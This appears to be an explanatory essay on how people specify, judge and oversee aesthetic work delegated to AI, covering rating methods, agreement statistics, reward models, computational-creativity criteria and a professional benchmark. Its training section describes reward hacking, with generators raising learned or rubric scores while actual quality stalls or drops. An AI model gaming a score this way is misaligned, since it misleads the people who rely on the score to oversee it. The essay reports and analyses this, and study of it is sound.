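# Specifying and overseeing aesthetic goals for AI

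## What it means to hand an aesthetic judgment to a machine

An aesthetic judgment is a verdict on how good, beautiful, interesting or fitting a work is, rather than whether it is correct. People now ask AI systems to make these judgments, and to act on them when drafting posters, writing stories or laying out web pages. This is delegation, in which an AI system makes aesthetic choices that the person responsible neither makes nor reviews one by one. The person or group the system works for is called the principal. Research on the subject borrows from psychologists, who have long had to rate creative work, and from machine learning researchers, who turn human preferences into a training signal.

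Suppose a small theatre needs a poster for *The Cherry Orchard*. The manager gives a design system the title, the dates and a short brief asking for something melancholy but funny, with no blossom. She now has three separate problems. She has to state the goal, check the result without a correct answer to compare it to, and oversee a system most of whose choices she never sees.

Stating the goal is hard because "melancholy but funny" rules out very little, and she may only find out what she wanted when she sees a draft that lacks it. A specification is whatever people use to tell the system what to aim for. It can be a brief, a folder of posters the theatre liked, a learned score, a long series of choices among drafts, or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for scoring a work. The computer scientist Graeme Ritchie drew up criteria of this sort for creative programs.

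When a poster comes back, somebody has to decide whether it is any good. Suppose it is, and the theatre hands over the whole season: eight productions, each with a poster, a programme cover and dozens of images for social media. The system now makes hundreds of choices of typeface, crop and colour, and discards most of its drafts before anyone sees them. Even if the manager judges each poster perfectly, she can't tell from the remaining drafts whether the best one was discarded, and she may approve eight posters one at a time without noticing that they all look alike.

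### What a program can check

AI training has advanced fastest on tasks where a program can check the answers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, receives a reward for each, and learns to favour the kinds of attempts that received higher rewards. If a program can recognise a good answer, nobody has to demonstrate how to reach one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from this kind of training, gives the examples of a maths answer that matches the known result and a code patch that passes its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds formal proofs, which a proof checker such as Lean can verify, and factual questions, whose answers a program can look up in a database.

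Looking up a fact is a weaker check than a proof. "The theatre opened in 1911" is true or false whatever anyone thinks, but looking it up is only as reliable as the record. Tests for code are also imperfect, because a model can find a patch that passes them without fixing the fault, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide* acknowledges. Still, each of these checks can be right or wrong about something that doesn't depend on the judge's opinion.

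A program can check that a poster has the right dates, prints at the correct size, and has lettering that stands out from the background. A poster can pass all these checks and still be dreadful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training models from people's preferences, makes the point with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. Unlike the question of who is president of the United States, which the book uses for contrast, the question of which poem is better has no answer to look up.

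Judging tends to be easier than making, which is somewhat reassuring. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had a small language model write several stories from one prompt, compare them in pairs and pick its favourite. The favourites beat single drafts more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of drafts. But another AI model, GPT-5.2, judged which story was better, so the experiment shows only that the small model's picks tended to agree with a bigger model's. Human readers might pick differently.

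### Error and taste

Suppose the theatre's board disagrees about two posters. One member chose whichever poster came up first, and another didn't notice that the date is illegible from across the street. Both made errors. A third member likes bare typography and a fourth likes painted scenes. Both have looked carefully and will give the same answer next week. These two differ in taste, though philosophers since Hume have argued over whether one of them might still be the better judge.

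Asking the machine to judge again helps to separate error from taste. Showing it the posters in the other order, or pointing out the illegible date, will often remove an error but leave a taste unchanged. The test isn't perfect, because a settled prejudice also survives repetition.

The distinction matters for what a system should learn. If qualified judges agree, a system that departs from them is probably making a mistake, but if they legitimately differ, there is no single verdict to copy. Averages hide whether judges agree. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Special and General Computational Aesthetics* that the same mean score can come from consensus or from sharply polarised opinion. A poster that ten people each rate 5 out of 10 has the same mean as one that five people rate 9 and five rate 1, but the first bores everyone, while the second might persuade half its viewers to buy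 tickets.

### The consensual assessment technique

Psychologists who study creativity met this difficulty long before it arose in AI, and their standard answer is to ask people who know the field rather than look for a formula. The social psychologist Teresa Amabile turned that into a procedure, the consensual assessment technique. *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) defines a product as creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. Appropriate observers are people familiar with the domain, such as artists for collages and poets for haiku.

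In many of Amabile's studies, participants made paper collages in about fifteen minutes. Judges rate the works without training, a list of criteria or discussion with one another. They compare the works with each other rather than with great art, and each judge sees them in a different random order. When researchers try a new kind of task, they also ask for ratings of technical quality and aesthetic appeal, to check that judges aren't just calling the works they like creative.

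The technique rests on two assumptions. One is that suitable judges can agree reliably about creativity even though nobody can list the features they respond to. The other is that creativity comes in degrees, so judges can agree that one collage is more creative than another. If the reliability of the ratings reaches about 0.70, where 1 is perfect, researchers average them.

Hennessey and colleagues go further and treat agreement as validity by definition. If appropriate judges independently agree that a work is highly creative, then it is. This rule is convenient for comparing groups in an experiment, but judges can still agree when something unrelated to the work affects their ratings. In one of Hennessey's studies, judges given information about the makers' ages, whether true or false, rated the work as more creative than judges given none, yet agreement within each group was high.

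The reliability figure also rises with the size of the panel. The formula Amabile first used is nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two of them. With a correlation of only 0.2, ten judges give a reliability of 0.71, which passes, and a hundred give 0.96. Cseh and Jeffries (2019) discuss a similar case in *A Scattered CAT*, their review of the method. On a set of more than 200 poems, a panel of 106 students scored 0.94 for agreement and ten expert poets scored 0.83, but the students scored only 0.53 when their panel was also cut to ten. The same review found other tasks, such as rating fashion illustrations, where novices agreed about as well as experts, so there is no general rule for how much expertise a judge needs.

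The theatre could use the technique on twenty drafts to learn which ones a panel of designers thought most creative. It would not learn whether any draft was good enough, because a panel can agree closely on how to rank twenty dull posters. The theatre also could not reconvene the designers for every social media image. *Evaluating Computational Creativity* (Lamb, Brown and Clarke, 2018) points out that a program cannot run the technique on its own work, because the technique requires a group of experts.

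### Two measures of agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how closely the verdicts of independent judges match. Kendall's W measures it for rankings, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (everyone gives the same order). For example, if two judges rank three posters A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, W is about 0.78.

Add up the ranks each poster received: A has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, B has 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, and C has 9. The average total is 6. The totals differ from it by −2, −1 and 3, and the squares of those differences add up to 14. Had all three judges agreed, the totals would have been 3, 6 and 9, and the squares would have added up to 18. W is the ratio of the two, 14/18, or 0.78. For m judges and n works without ties, the general formula is

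W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where S is the sum of squares, here 14.

A W of 0.78 from a panel this small is weak evidence of agreement, because three judges who ranked three posters at random would reach at least that value about one time in five.

Krippendorff's alpha can be used with scores and categories as well as ranks, even when judges skipped some of the works. It is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement among the judges and D_e is the disagreement expected if their scores were assigned at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for systematic disagreement.

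The two measures can give very different results for the same scores. Suppose one judge gives three posters 5, 6 and 7, and a harsher judge gives them 3, 4 and 5. The rankings match, so W is 1. If alpha measures disagreement by the squared gap between scores, D_o is 4, because the two scores for each poster are 2 apart. The average squared gap across all pairs of the six scores is also 4, so alpha is 0. If the theatre only wants to know which poster to print, W is the better guide. If it wants to print every poster that scores above 5, the judges' different standards matter a great deal.

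### How choices become a score

A preference pair is two works with a record of which one a judge preferred. Pairs are easier to give than marks out of ten, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns a heap of them into one number per work. It gives each work i a score s_i and sets the chance that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)),

where exp is the exponential function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of 1 means 73% and a lead of 2 means 88%. Only the gap counts. Add ten to every score and nothing changes, so a score on this scale can predict that one poster will beat another but cannot certify that either is good.

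The fitting algorithm starts with arbitrary scores. For each pair, it calculates the probability that the formula gives to the judge's actual choice. If that probability is low, it raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. It keeps going through the pairs until no change to the scores would make the recorded choices more likely. If 60 out of 100 theatregoers prefer the painted poster to the typographic one, and there are no other pairs to fit, the painted poster's score ends up about 0.41 higher.

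That method only covers works people have already compared. A reward model extends it to new works by taking in the work itself and producing a score. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the judges' choices more probable. For text, Lambert explains, the reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number.

This step mixes up error and taste. The gap of 0.41 comes out the same whether a hundred people all waver between the posters or sixty love the painted one and forty hate it, because Bradley-Terry treats disagreement as noise around one underlying order. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the sampling and the fitting amount to a rule for combining people's preferences. If the sixty are subscribers and the forty are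 the students the theatre hopes to attract, a system that follows the score will make posters for subscribers, even though nobody on the board voted for that.

The raters also set a ceiling. Preferences from non-experts cannot certify expert quality, as *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) argues about training models to write.

### Training on the score, and reward hacking

Once developers have a reward model, they use it to train a generator in a loop. The generator produces works, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make works like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the generator drifts from its original behaviour. The loop may run for thousands of rounds, with no person looking at most of the output.

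A model judge, which is a general AI model prompted or trained to compare or grade works, can take the reward model's place. One widely used prompt, which Lambert reproduces, includes an instruction not to be swayed by the order or length of the answers, which suggests that both can bias the judge. Developers often turn off the randomness in such a judge to make its ratings more consistent, but the ratings can still be biased.

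Either way, the generator gets better at whatever raises its score. This becomes reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. If the posters people chose in the past had large faces, the theatre may end up with a season of posters dominated by enormous faces. Lambert lists real examples from text, such as wordy, confident answers that score well but are no more helpful. He also describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a generator to score well on one model and tracked its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first score stopped carrying over to the second, even though both models had learned from the same pool of preferences. Lambert thinks some of this is unavoidable whenever the reward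 is a learned model.

Someone who looks only at scores on written criteria can also wrongly conclude that training is going well. When Motwani and colleagues trained a story writer against a fixed rubric, its rubric score climbed steadily towards the maximum, but the share of its stories that GPT-5.2 preferred to the original model's fluctuated without consistent improvement.

For any system that makes aesthetic judgments for people, we can ask what someone specified, who judged the results, and what checked the judge. For that story writer, the answers are a fixed rubric, a model judge, and GPT-5.2, which compared finished stories. GPT-5.2 could be wrong too. Motwani and colleagues also had human readers evaluate their own method, which keeps adding new criteria during training. The readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

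## Written criteria from computational creativity research

Researchers in computational creativity, a branch of AI, build programs that paint, write stories, compose music or invent mathematical concepts, and ask whether the results count as creative. Many of them called their programs creative without justifying the word. From 2001, a few tried to say in advance what evidence would justify it. Their programs were weak by today's standards but, like the theatre manager, the researchers first had to state what they wanted from a machine before they had seen it.

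### Ritchie's eighteen criteria

*Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (Ritchie, 2007) is the most formal attempt to write such criteria. It starts with two ratings between 0 and 1, which human judges would normally supply. Typicality is how far a work belongs to the intended kind, such as poetry, and value is how good it is as an example of that kind. Researchers testing a joke-writing program called JAPE collected essentially the same two ratings when they asked people whether each item was a joke and how funny it was.

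Ritchie includes typicality, an odd thing to reward in a creative program, because the poetry generators of the time could not reliably produce texts that people would recognise as poems, so doing that was an achievement. He avoids asking judges about originality because they would compare a poem with everything they had read, and he wanted to know what was new for the program. Instead, he treats a work as novel if it is atypical of its genre or differs from the program's inspiring set, the works that guided the program's construction.

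He also ignores the program's internal workings. He argues that people judge human artists without knowing what they were thinking, and that if researchers write a favourite mechanism into the definition of creativity, they can no longer test whether that mechanism produces it.

From these ingredients Ritchie builds 18 criteria, which he sorts into groups:

| Group | Criteria | What they measure |
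|---|---|---|
| Basic success | 1, 2, 9 | Average typicality; share of the output that is typical; share of the inspiring set that the program reproduces |
| Unrestrained quality | 3, 4 | Average value; share of the output that is good |
| Conventional skill | 5 | Share of the typical works that are good |
| Unconventional skill | 6, 7, 8a | Good atypical works as a share of all output, of the atypical works, and of the good works |
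| Avoiding replication | 10a | Share of the output that is not in the inspiring set |
| Basic success without replication | 11, 13, 15 | Average typicality of the new works; typical new works as a share of all output, and of the new works |
| Unrestrained quality without replication | 12, 14, 16 | Average value of the new works; good new works as a share of all output, and of the new works |
| Conventional skill without replication | 17 | Share of the new works that are good and typical |
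| Unconventional skill without replication | 18 | Share of the new works that are good and atypical |

(The letter "a" marks a revised version. The originals of 8 and 10 could require dividing by zero.)

Words like "good" and "typical" need cut-off points, and Ritchie leaves these open. A work counts as typical if its typicality is at least α, as atypical if its typicality is at most β, and as good if its value is at least γ. The program meets a criterion if its score exceeds a fourth threshold, θ. Writing R for the set of results and I for the inspiring set, four of the criteria are:

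Criterion 1: average typicality of R > θ

Criterion 4: (number of works in R with value ≥ γ) / (number of works in R) > θ

Criterion 7: (number of works in R with value ≥ γ and typicality ≤ β) / (number of works in R with typicality ≤ β) > θ

Criterion 10a: 1 − (number of works in both I and R) / (number of works in R) > θ

Suppose a program writes ten poems, and judges give them these invented ratings:

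| Poem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Value | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Poem 3 is a word-for-word copy of a poem in the inspiring set. The thresholds are β = 0.4, γ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5. The average typicality is 0.61, so the program passes criterion 1. Four of the ten poems (3, 6, 8 and 9) are good, so it scores 0.4 on criterion 4 and fails. Three poems (8, 9 and 10) are atypical and two of those are good, so it scores 0.67 on criterion 7 and passes. One poem in ten is a copy, so it scores 0.9 on criterion 10a and passes. The program seems mediocre overall but does well when its poems are atypical.

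With the same poems and ratings, lowering γ to 0.6 makes poems 2 and 7 count as good. The score on criterion 4 rises to 0.6, and the program passes all four criteria. If γ is 0.8 instead, only poems 6 and 9 are good. The scores fall to 0.2 on criterion 4 and 0.33 on criterion 7, so the program fails both. With γ back at 0.7 and β changed to 0.2, the only atypical poem is poem 10, which is bad, so the score on criterion 7 drops from 0.67 to zero.

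The choice of thresholds also affects results on real data. Pablo Gervás applied the criteria to WASP, his program for writing four-line stanzas in Spanish, whose inspiring set was one sixteenth-century sonnet. Volunteers rated 168 stanzas, of which 24% counted as good with the quality threshold at 0.7, 50% at 0.5, and 68% at 0.3. The share of atypical stanzas that counted as good was 12% with every threshold at 0.7 and 45% when he lowered only the quality threshold to 0.3. When he lowered the typicality thresholds to 0.3 as well, the share was zero. Gervás suggested fixing the thresholds beforehand to suit the domain or the aims of the system.

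One way to set such thresholds is to use ratings of human work. In a study of computer-generated melodies that Ritchie describes, Haenen and Rauchas set one quality threshold at 3.87 out of 5, their judges' average rating for melodies by human composers. Eight of the program's 21 melodies scored higher. Researchers could defend this standard, though it depends on which human melodies they pick.

Ritchie objected that people treated his criteria as a checklist for measuring how creative a program was, when he had meant them as a repertoire to choose from. He points out that criteria 1 and 2 are not evidence of creativity, and that avoiding replication means little if the new works are bad. He also objected when researchers kept his formulas but changed the inputs. The team behind Divago, a program that blends concepts such as "horse" and "bird", replaced the human value ratings with a measure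 of how well each blend met the program's input goal. Divago's search already used that measure, so its perfect average quality of 1.0 in the experiment on imaginary creatures mostly reflects how well the search worked and is little evidence that anyone would like the creatures.

### The tripod, FACE and IDEA

Simon Colton, who built the art program The Painting Fool, thought that leaving out the process was a mistake. In 2008 he proposed a "creative tripod" of skill, appreciation and imagination, all of which a program needs to be seen as creative. He based it on the complaints people make when they dismiss software as uncreative. As Pease and Colton later restated them in *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity*, the complaints are that the software lacks skill, has no appreciation of what it is doing or making, or shows no imagination.

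Colton claimed that the audience must perceive these qualities in the program, whether or not it has them in some deeper sense. This makes the tripod easy to apply but also easy to misuse. Jordanous (2012), in *A Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems*, noted that Colton demonstrated it on two of his own systems and never addressed who should decide. According to Lamb and colleagues, Oliver Bown objected that without definitions nobody can tell imagination from a trivial imitation of it. A programmer can add a random number generator and call it imagination. Colton and his collaborators later found that three qualities were not enough to satisfy sceptics and added six more, including intentionality and accountability.

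By 2011 Pease and Colton wanted something more precise, as well as an alternative to the version of the Turing test then common in the field, in which people try to tell machine-made works from human ones. They argued that this test rewards pastiche and hides the context people use to judge a work. They cite a poetry reviewer who would find a certain poem about childbirth mediocre if a mother had written it and insightful if a man had.

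The FACE model lists four things software might produce. "Framing" information explains or justifies a work. An "aesthetic measure" is a standard for judging works. A "concept" is an idea for a work, and an "expression" is a particular work that carries it out. For each, the software might produce either a single item or a method for producing such items, which makes eight kinds of creative act.

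Pease and Colton illustrate this with Gustave Verbeek's comics, which tell half a story upright and the other half upside down. The concept is that a picture must make sense both ways up, and the expression is the drawing. The aesthetic measure is the idea of art that means different things from different viewpoints. The framing information might cover Verbeek's motives and the history of the genre.

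An evaluator can count a program's creative acts, or give more credit for more kinds of act. Pease and Colton suggest that one might rate software as more creative if it invents and uses an aesthetic measure than if it only applies one that somebody supplied. This makes sense for modelling creativity but is awkward for delegation. If the theatre's design system dropped "melancholy but funny" in favour of its own standard, it would earn extra credit under FACE for the very change the manager would complain about. FACE also may not measure what other methods measure. Lamb and colleagues report that in one comparison it ranked music improvisation programs in the opposite order to the other methods.

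The companion model, IDEA, deals with the effect on an audience. Each person i reports a change in well-being, wb_i, from −1 (felt worse) to 1 (felt better), and the mental effort they spent on the work, from 0 to 1. For n people with an average well-being change of m, two of the measures are:

popularity = (1/2n) Σ (1 + wb_i)

divisiveness = (1/n) Σ |wb_i − m|

If a dull poster leaves every viewer at 0 and another puts half its viewers at 1 and half at −1, both have a popularity of 0.5. The dull one has a divisiveness of 0 and the other has 1, so IDEA distinguishes two posters that would have the same average score. "Provocation" is the average effort, and Pease and Colton combine it with the other measures. If viewers of the divisive poster spend an average effort of 0.9 on it, its score for "opinion forming" is (1 + 0.9)/2, or 0.95. If they barely had to think, it would score higher on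 "opinion splitting" instead.

The measures differ less than their names do. "Disgust", for example, uses the same formula as popularity with a minus sign instead of a plus, so the two always add up to 1. The formulas also apply to an "ideal audience", which nobody can recruit. At the last stage of development that Pease and Colton describe, "disorientation", a program's works are so unlike anything known that people have no context in which to judge them, and even an ideal audience could not tell whether the program was doing well.

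### SPECS

All of these schemes build in somebody's view of what creativity is. Jordanous took a different approach and asked evaluators to state their own view and then stick to it. Her Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems, or SPECS, has three steps:

1. Choose a definition of creativity that the system should satisfy.
2. Turn the definition into clearly stated standards.
3. Test the system against those standards and report the results.

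A survey of 75 papers on "creative" systems found that a third did not clearly state any evaluation criteria.

She offers a ready-made definition for the first step. She compared academic writing about creativity with ordinary usage, found 694 words that appeared significantly more often than expected, and grouped them into 14 components. Four concern the output: originality, value, variety and experimentation, and producing results. Three concern ability: general intellect, competence in the domain, and thinking and evaluation. Five describe the process: persistence, tolerance of uncertainty, progress over time, spontaneity, and independence. The last two are communication with others, and intention coupled with emotional involvement.

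The list describes how scholars talk about creativity, which may differ from what creativity is. Some components are also hard to apply to software. It isn't clear what would count as a program's emotional involvement, and Lamb and colleagues add that judges cannot assess many of the components without knowing how the program works.

The second step adapts the list to the domain. For musical improvisers, communication with other players and the audience matters more than correctness, while a program that proves theorems has to be accurate. In the third step, people rate the system on each component. Jordanous did this with four improvisation programs, and the judges found GenJam the most creative overall. They found it easier to work with the components than to simply say how creative a program was. Each developer could also see from the ratings what to improve, which was Jordanous's main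 purpose.

### Five systems, four methods

Jordanous also tested SPECS with judges who had little information. Two judges rated five systems based on what they learned from seven-minute talks at the field's 2011 conference in Mexico. *The longer term value of creativity judgements in computational creativity* (Jordanous, 2016) reports the results. The systems were a collage-making module of The Painting Fool; a poetry generator; DARCI, which produces images to match adjectives; a reconstruction of MINSTREL, an older story generator; and a program that composes soundtracks to fit the emotions in a story.

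For SPECS, the judges rated each system from 0 to 10 on the 14 components and said which components were key in its domain. A system earned two points for a high rating on a key component, one for a middling rating, and none for a low or missing rating. Its score, out of 2, was its total points divided by the number of key components. Jordanous then reused the ratings of three components for the tripod, had two judges rate sample outputs for Ritchie's criteria, and asked the judges directly which systems they thought most creative.

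| System | SPECS score (out of 2) | Ritchie's criteria passed | Tripod average (out of 10) | Points from judges' own rankings (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARCI | 1.25 | 2 of 10 | 6.8 | 7 |
| Story generator | 0.86 | no rating | 6.8 | 5 |
| Poetry generator | 0.83 | 1 of 7 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Soundtrack generator | 0.83 | no rating | incomplete | 10 |
| Collage module | 0.50 | 1 of 8 | incomplete | 4 |

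DARCI ranked first under SPECS and Ritchie's criteria, while the poetry generator ranked first under the tripod. Both judges preferred the soundtrack generator, and the poetry generator came joint last in their opinion. They disliked its focus on reproducing a target poem, but it still scored 8.5 for skill and 8.0 for appreciation.

The scores are less trustworthy than their decimal places make them look. The tripod scores reuse SPECS ratings, so any agreement between the two is partly built in. The judges named four key components for DARCI and seven for the story generator, so the two systems were scored on different things. A missing rating counted as zero, so a poor talk could lower a good program's score, and the talk on the collage module gave the judges no basis for rating skill or appreciation. All three systems that they could rate on Ritchie's criteria passed 10a, so their output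 was more than copies of the inspiring set. Only DARCI passed any other criterion. The two judges also disagreed. One thought the collage module "quite creative" and the other "not at all creative".

Five years later, Jordanous counted citations as an outside check on the ratings. The paper on DARCI had the most, with 13, in line with the ratings. The collage module, which had come last or joint last on every method, was second with 11. The judges' favourite, the soundtrack generator, had the fewest, with 5. When self-citations were excluded, the poetry generator came first, with 8. Citations reflect reputation and how active the authors are as well as merit, and Jordanous treats the comparison as indicative only. It does show how hard it is to find a way to tell good creativity judgments from bad ones.

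### Ventura's monkeys

In 2008 Dan Ventura designed a thought experiment to make the criteria fail. *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems* describes an imaginary program called RASTER, which makes black-and-white images of 450 by 350 pixels. RASTER fills the grid at random, then takes a random picture from the web, converts it to black and white, and compares the two. If they are close enough, it outputs the image it generated. If not, it starts again.

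Almost every attempt fails, because there are 2 to the power of 157,500 possible images. But given unlimited time, the program does produce pictures, and every picture it outputs is recognisable. Ventura uses recognisability to measure both typicality and value, and gives RASTER no inspiring set. Most of Ritchie's criteria then become redundant, undefined or trivially zero, leaving only average value, share of good works, and avoiding replication. RASTER's score on all three approaches 1 as the closeness requirement tightens, so it passes whatever the value of θ. Ventura argues that RASTER also satisfies the tripod, with random search as imagination, the comparison step as appreciation, and consistently recognisable output as skill.

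RASTER's score for avoiding replication is especially strange. In the limit, every image it outputs is identical to a black-and-white version of a picture already on the web, yet each counts as perfectly original. This is because the web pictures never guided the search and so, on Ventura's reading, do not belong to the inspiring set.

A second program, iRASTER, saves time by mutating and recombining a set of example images. Because these examples are an inspiring set, more criteria apply, and iRASTER passes six of seven. Ventura is sure that RASTER is not creative and less sure about iRASTER. To repair the test, he proposes that an evaluator could either require a program to pass a good share of the full list of criteria or add a nineteenth criterion for efficiency, the number of finished works divided by the total number of finished and discarded works. RASTER would score practically zero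 on that. It is also the only one of these criteria that counts drafts nobody sees, which the theatre manager had no way to view.

Lamb and colleagues reply that Ventura himself disabled most of the criteria by leaving out the inspiring set and treating typicality and quality as the same thing. They think the criteria may still have some value when evaluators apply them properly. Jordanous (2018), in *Creativity vs quality*, replies that Ventura tested only quality, in the form of recognisability, and not creativity. Ritchie had conceded a year before Ventura's paper that his own framework cannot distinguish random generation from any other method.

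These replies explain how RASTER meets the criteria, but they don't solve the problem. Ritchie's rules don't forbid Ventura's choices, as Ventura points out, and a developer who wanted a flattering result could make similar choices less openly. Meeting the criteria is not sufficient for creativity, and Ritchie never said it was. But a specification that works only when everyone applies it in good faith is a weak check on a system that learns to maximise its score.

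### Creativity and quality

Jordanous's reply to Ventura depends on the distinction between creativity and quality, which the field has often overlooked. Psychologists usually define a creative work as one that is both original and effective, so quality is part of creativity, but a work can be excellent without being creative. For example, a competent poster in a familiar style may be exactly what the theatre needs.

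Researchers often confuse creativity with quality. Jordanous found that, of the 75 systems in her survey, researchers had discussed how creative 26 were, evaluated 32 only on quality or accuracy, and not evaluated 16 at all. Some studies labelled a quality measure as a creativity measure. For example, one team working on musical harmony proposed a "creativity metric" that measured how closely the output resembled the music in the program's own knowledge base, so a program that copied that music would score very well. Conversely, other researchers adapted Amabile's consensual assessment technique, which she designed for creativity, to judge whether melodies succeeded in a given style.

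Ordinary judges also struggle to rate creativity. One participant in Jordanous's studies, who was unsure that a computer could be creative, gave up judging creativity and rated each piece on "how much I *liked* it". Ratings labelled "creativity" may therefore measure something closer to popularity.

Asking people to rate novelty instead can favor random output. Lamb and colleagues describe a study in which people found random statements more surprising than anything a person or a program had written, but rated them poorly on everything else. They also report that when non-experts used Ritchie's criteria, the tripod, or IDEA, their ratings on the separate criteria were not independent. The separate scores may therefore reflect a single overall impression.

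The distinction between quality and novelty belongs in the brief for delegated work. A system that aims for quality has an incentive to stay close to what people already like, while one that aims for novelty will produce more failures that somebody has to sort through.

### What became of the criteria

In *Should we pursue SOTA in Computational Creativity?* ("SOTA" means "state of the art"), Jordanous reports that Ritchie's criteria were once quite popular, but that researchers seldom used them by 2022. Critics disliked their exclusive focus on output, and nobody had settled how to choose the thresholds. She knew of no one who had used IDEA. Researchers usually applied FACE and the tripod through subjective judgments that are hard to repeat consistently, and few people outside the field had adopted any of its methods.

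She proposed borrowing a practice from machine learning and holding annual competitions, in which whoever sets a task also sets the measure for it. She accepted that the measures would be imperfect, but thought a stand-in could be good enough as long as everyone remembered that it was one. Researchers in text generation, for example, had made great progress while scoring their systems with BLEU, a measure designed for machine translation. She also quoted Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Human judging was the practical obstacle. A contest for programs that design Minecraft settlements was so demanding to judge that the organisers began to look into automatic scoring.

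Since then, researchers have started giving written criteria to language models. *CLIN* (2026) presents a framework that uses language models to evaluate creativity in short Persian literary texts, and acknowledges that trying a broader range of models would show more about how robust the framework is. The prompts in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) divide judging among three roles. A "criterion analyst" receives a problem, a proposed solution, and a criterion with its definition, and discusses with a "problem analyst" and a "solution analyst" whether the solution reasonably fulfils the criterion.

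This resembles the last two steps of SPECS with a model as the judge, but the instruction for handling missing information is very different. In 2011, the judges left a rating blank when a seven-minute talk omitted information they needed. Under the 2026 prompt, the model must fill in missing details with reasonable assumptions.

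## Expert panels and what professionals agree on

When Jordanous's two judges disagreed about whether a collage program was creative, nobody could tell whether one of them was wrong. Researchers usually average such verdicts or take a majority vote. Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* for keeping the disagreement. They call it convergence when professionals agree on something they can check, such as whether text is legible, and divergence when several judgments can be valid at once. In their study, one reviewer found an AI-generated advertisement "editorial and stylish", while another found it heavy and cheap-looking.

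### How the benchmark works

Hopkins and colleagues recruited 28 professionals from 13 countries to judge AI-generated work in five domains: ad images, brand images, product videos, landing pages and desktop apps. Five or slightly more people judged each domain. In each domain, four AI models competed on the same prompts, which the researchers had adapted from professionals' own prompts and materials.

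The 93 prompts cover three stages of a project, which the researchers based partly on a survey of 50 creatives. At the ideation stage, the designer wants a promising direction and doesn't expect a finished product. At the mockup stage, the designer wants to develop the chosen direction. At the refinement stage, the designer wants specific edits to nearly finished work.

For each prompt, an evaluator compared four works in six pairs, without seeing the models' names, and picked the work they preferred in each pair. The evaluator then saw the resulting ranking and was asked what had influenced it. Finally, they rated each work from 1 to 5 on three scales: prompt adherence (whether it followed the prompt), usability (whether a professional could use it) and visual appeal (whether it was interesting, cohesive and polished). These ratings aren't independent of the ranking, because someone who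 has just seen their favourite at the top has a reason to rate it highly.

The researchers expected evaluators to agree most about prompt adherence and least about visual appeal. They report that agreement was consistently higher on prompt adherence, but they tabulate agreement coefficients by model and stage rather than by scale, so the size of the difference is unclear. The correlation between usability and visual appeal was also 0.82 by the refinement stage, so some evaluators may have been recording the same overall impression on both scales.

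The written comments fit the idea of convergence better. Evaluators complained about unreadable text, broken visual hierarchy and failures to follow instructions, and chose by taste when every option was competent. Usability was roughly an entry requirement. At the refinement stage, works with a usability rating of 5 finished in the top two 84% of the time, compared with 10% for works rated 1.

### Agreement by stage

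Hopkins and colleagues measured agreement on rankings with Kendall's W. Agreement rose from stage to stage for ad images, but for landing pages it fell after ideation.

| Domain and stage | Kendall's W | Average correlation between two evaluators | Gap between best and worst model (rating points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad images, ideation | 0.345 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Ad images, mockup | 0.436 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
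| Ad images, refinement | 0.549 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Landing pages, ideation | 0.484 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Landing pages, mockup | 0.293 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Landing pages, refinement | 0.333 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The third column is there because W is misleading for small panels. Five people who rank works at random will get an average W of 0.20, since a few of their rankings will match by luck. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Two effect sizes* page gives a formula that converts W into the average correlation between two judges:

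r = (mW − 1) / (m − 1),

where m is the number of judges. For ad images at ideation, with five judges, this is (5 × 0.345 − 1)/4, or 0.18. On this scale random ranking averages zero, and the landing-page mockups are not far above it.

Hopkins and colleagues attribute the two trends to what the evaluators were looking at. For ad images, the share of comments mentioning typography, which people can more or less check, rose from 3% at ideation to about 34% at refinement. For landing pages, Claude Opus 4.6 stood out at ideation, winning 80% of its pairings. By refinement, all four models produced acceptable pages, and evaluators increasingly justified their choices by personal preference.

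The last column of the table shows the gap between the highest and lowest model averages, each taken over the three rating scales. In the three rows where W is below 0.35, the gap is at most 0.25 points. In the other three, it is at least 0.61. A simpler explanation may be that evaluators agreed when some works were plainly better and disagreed when the works were similar in quality, whatever the stage. The averages can't settle this, because opposite tastes would cancel out and also leave a small gap.

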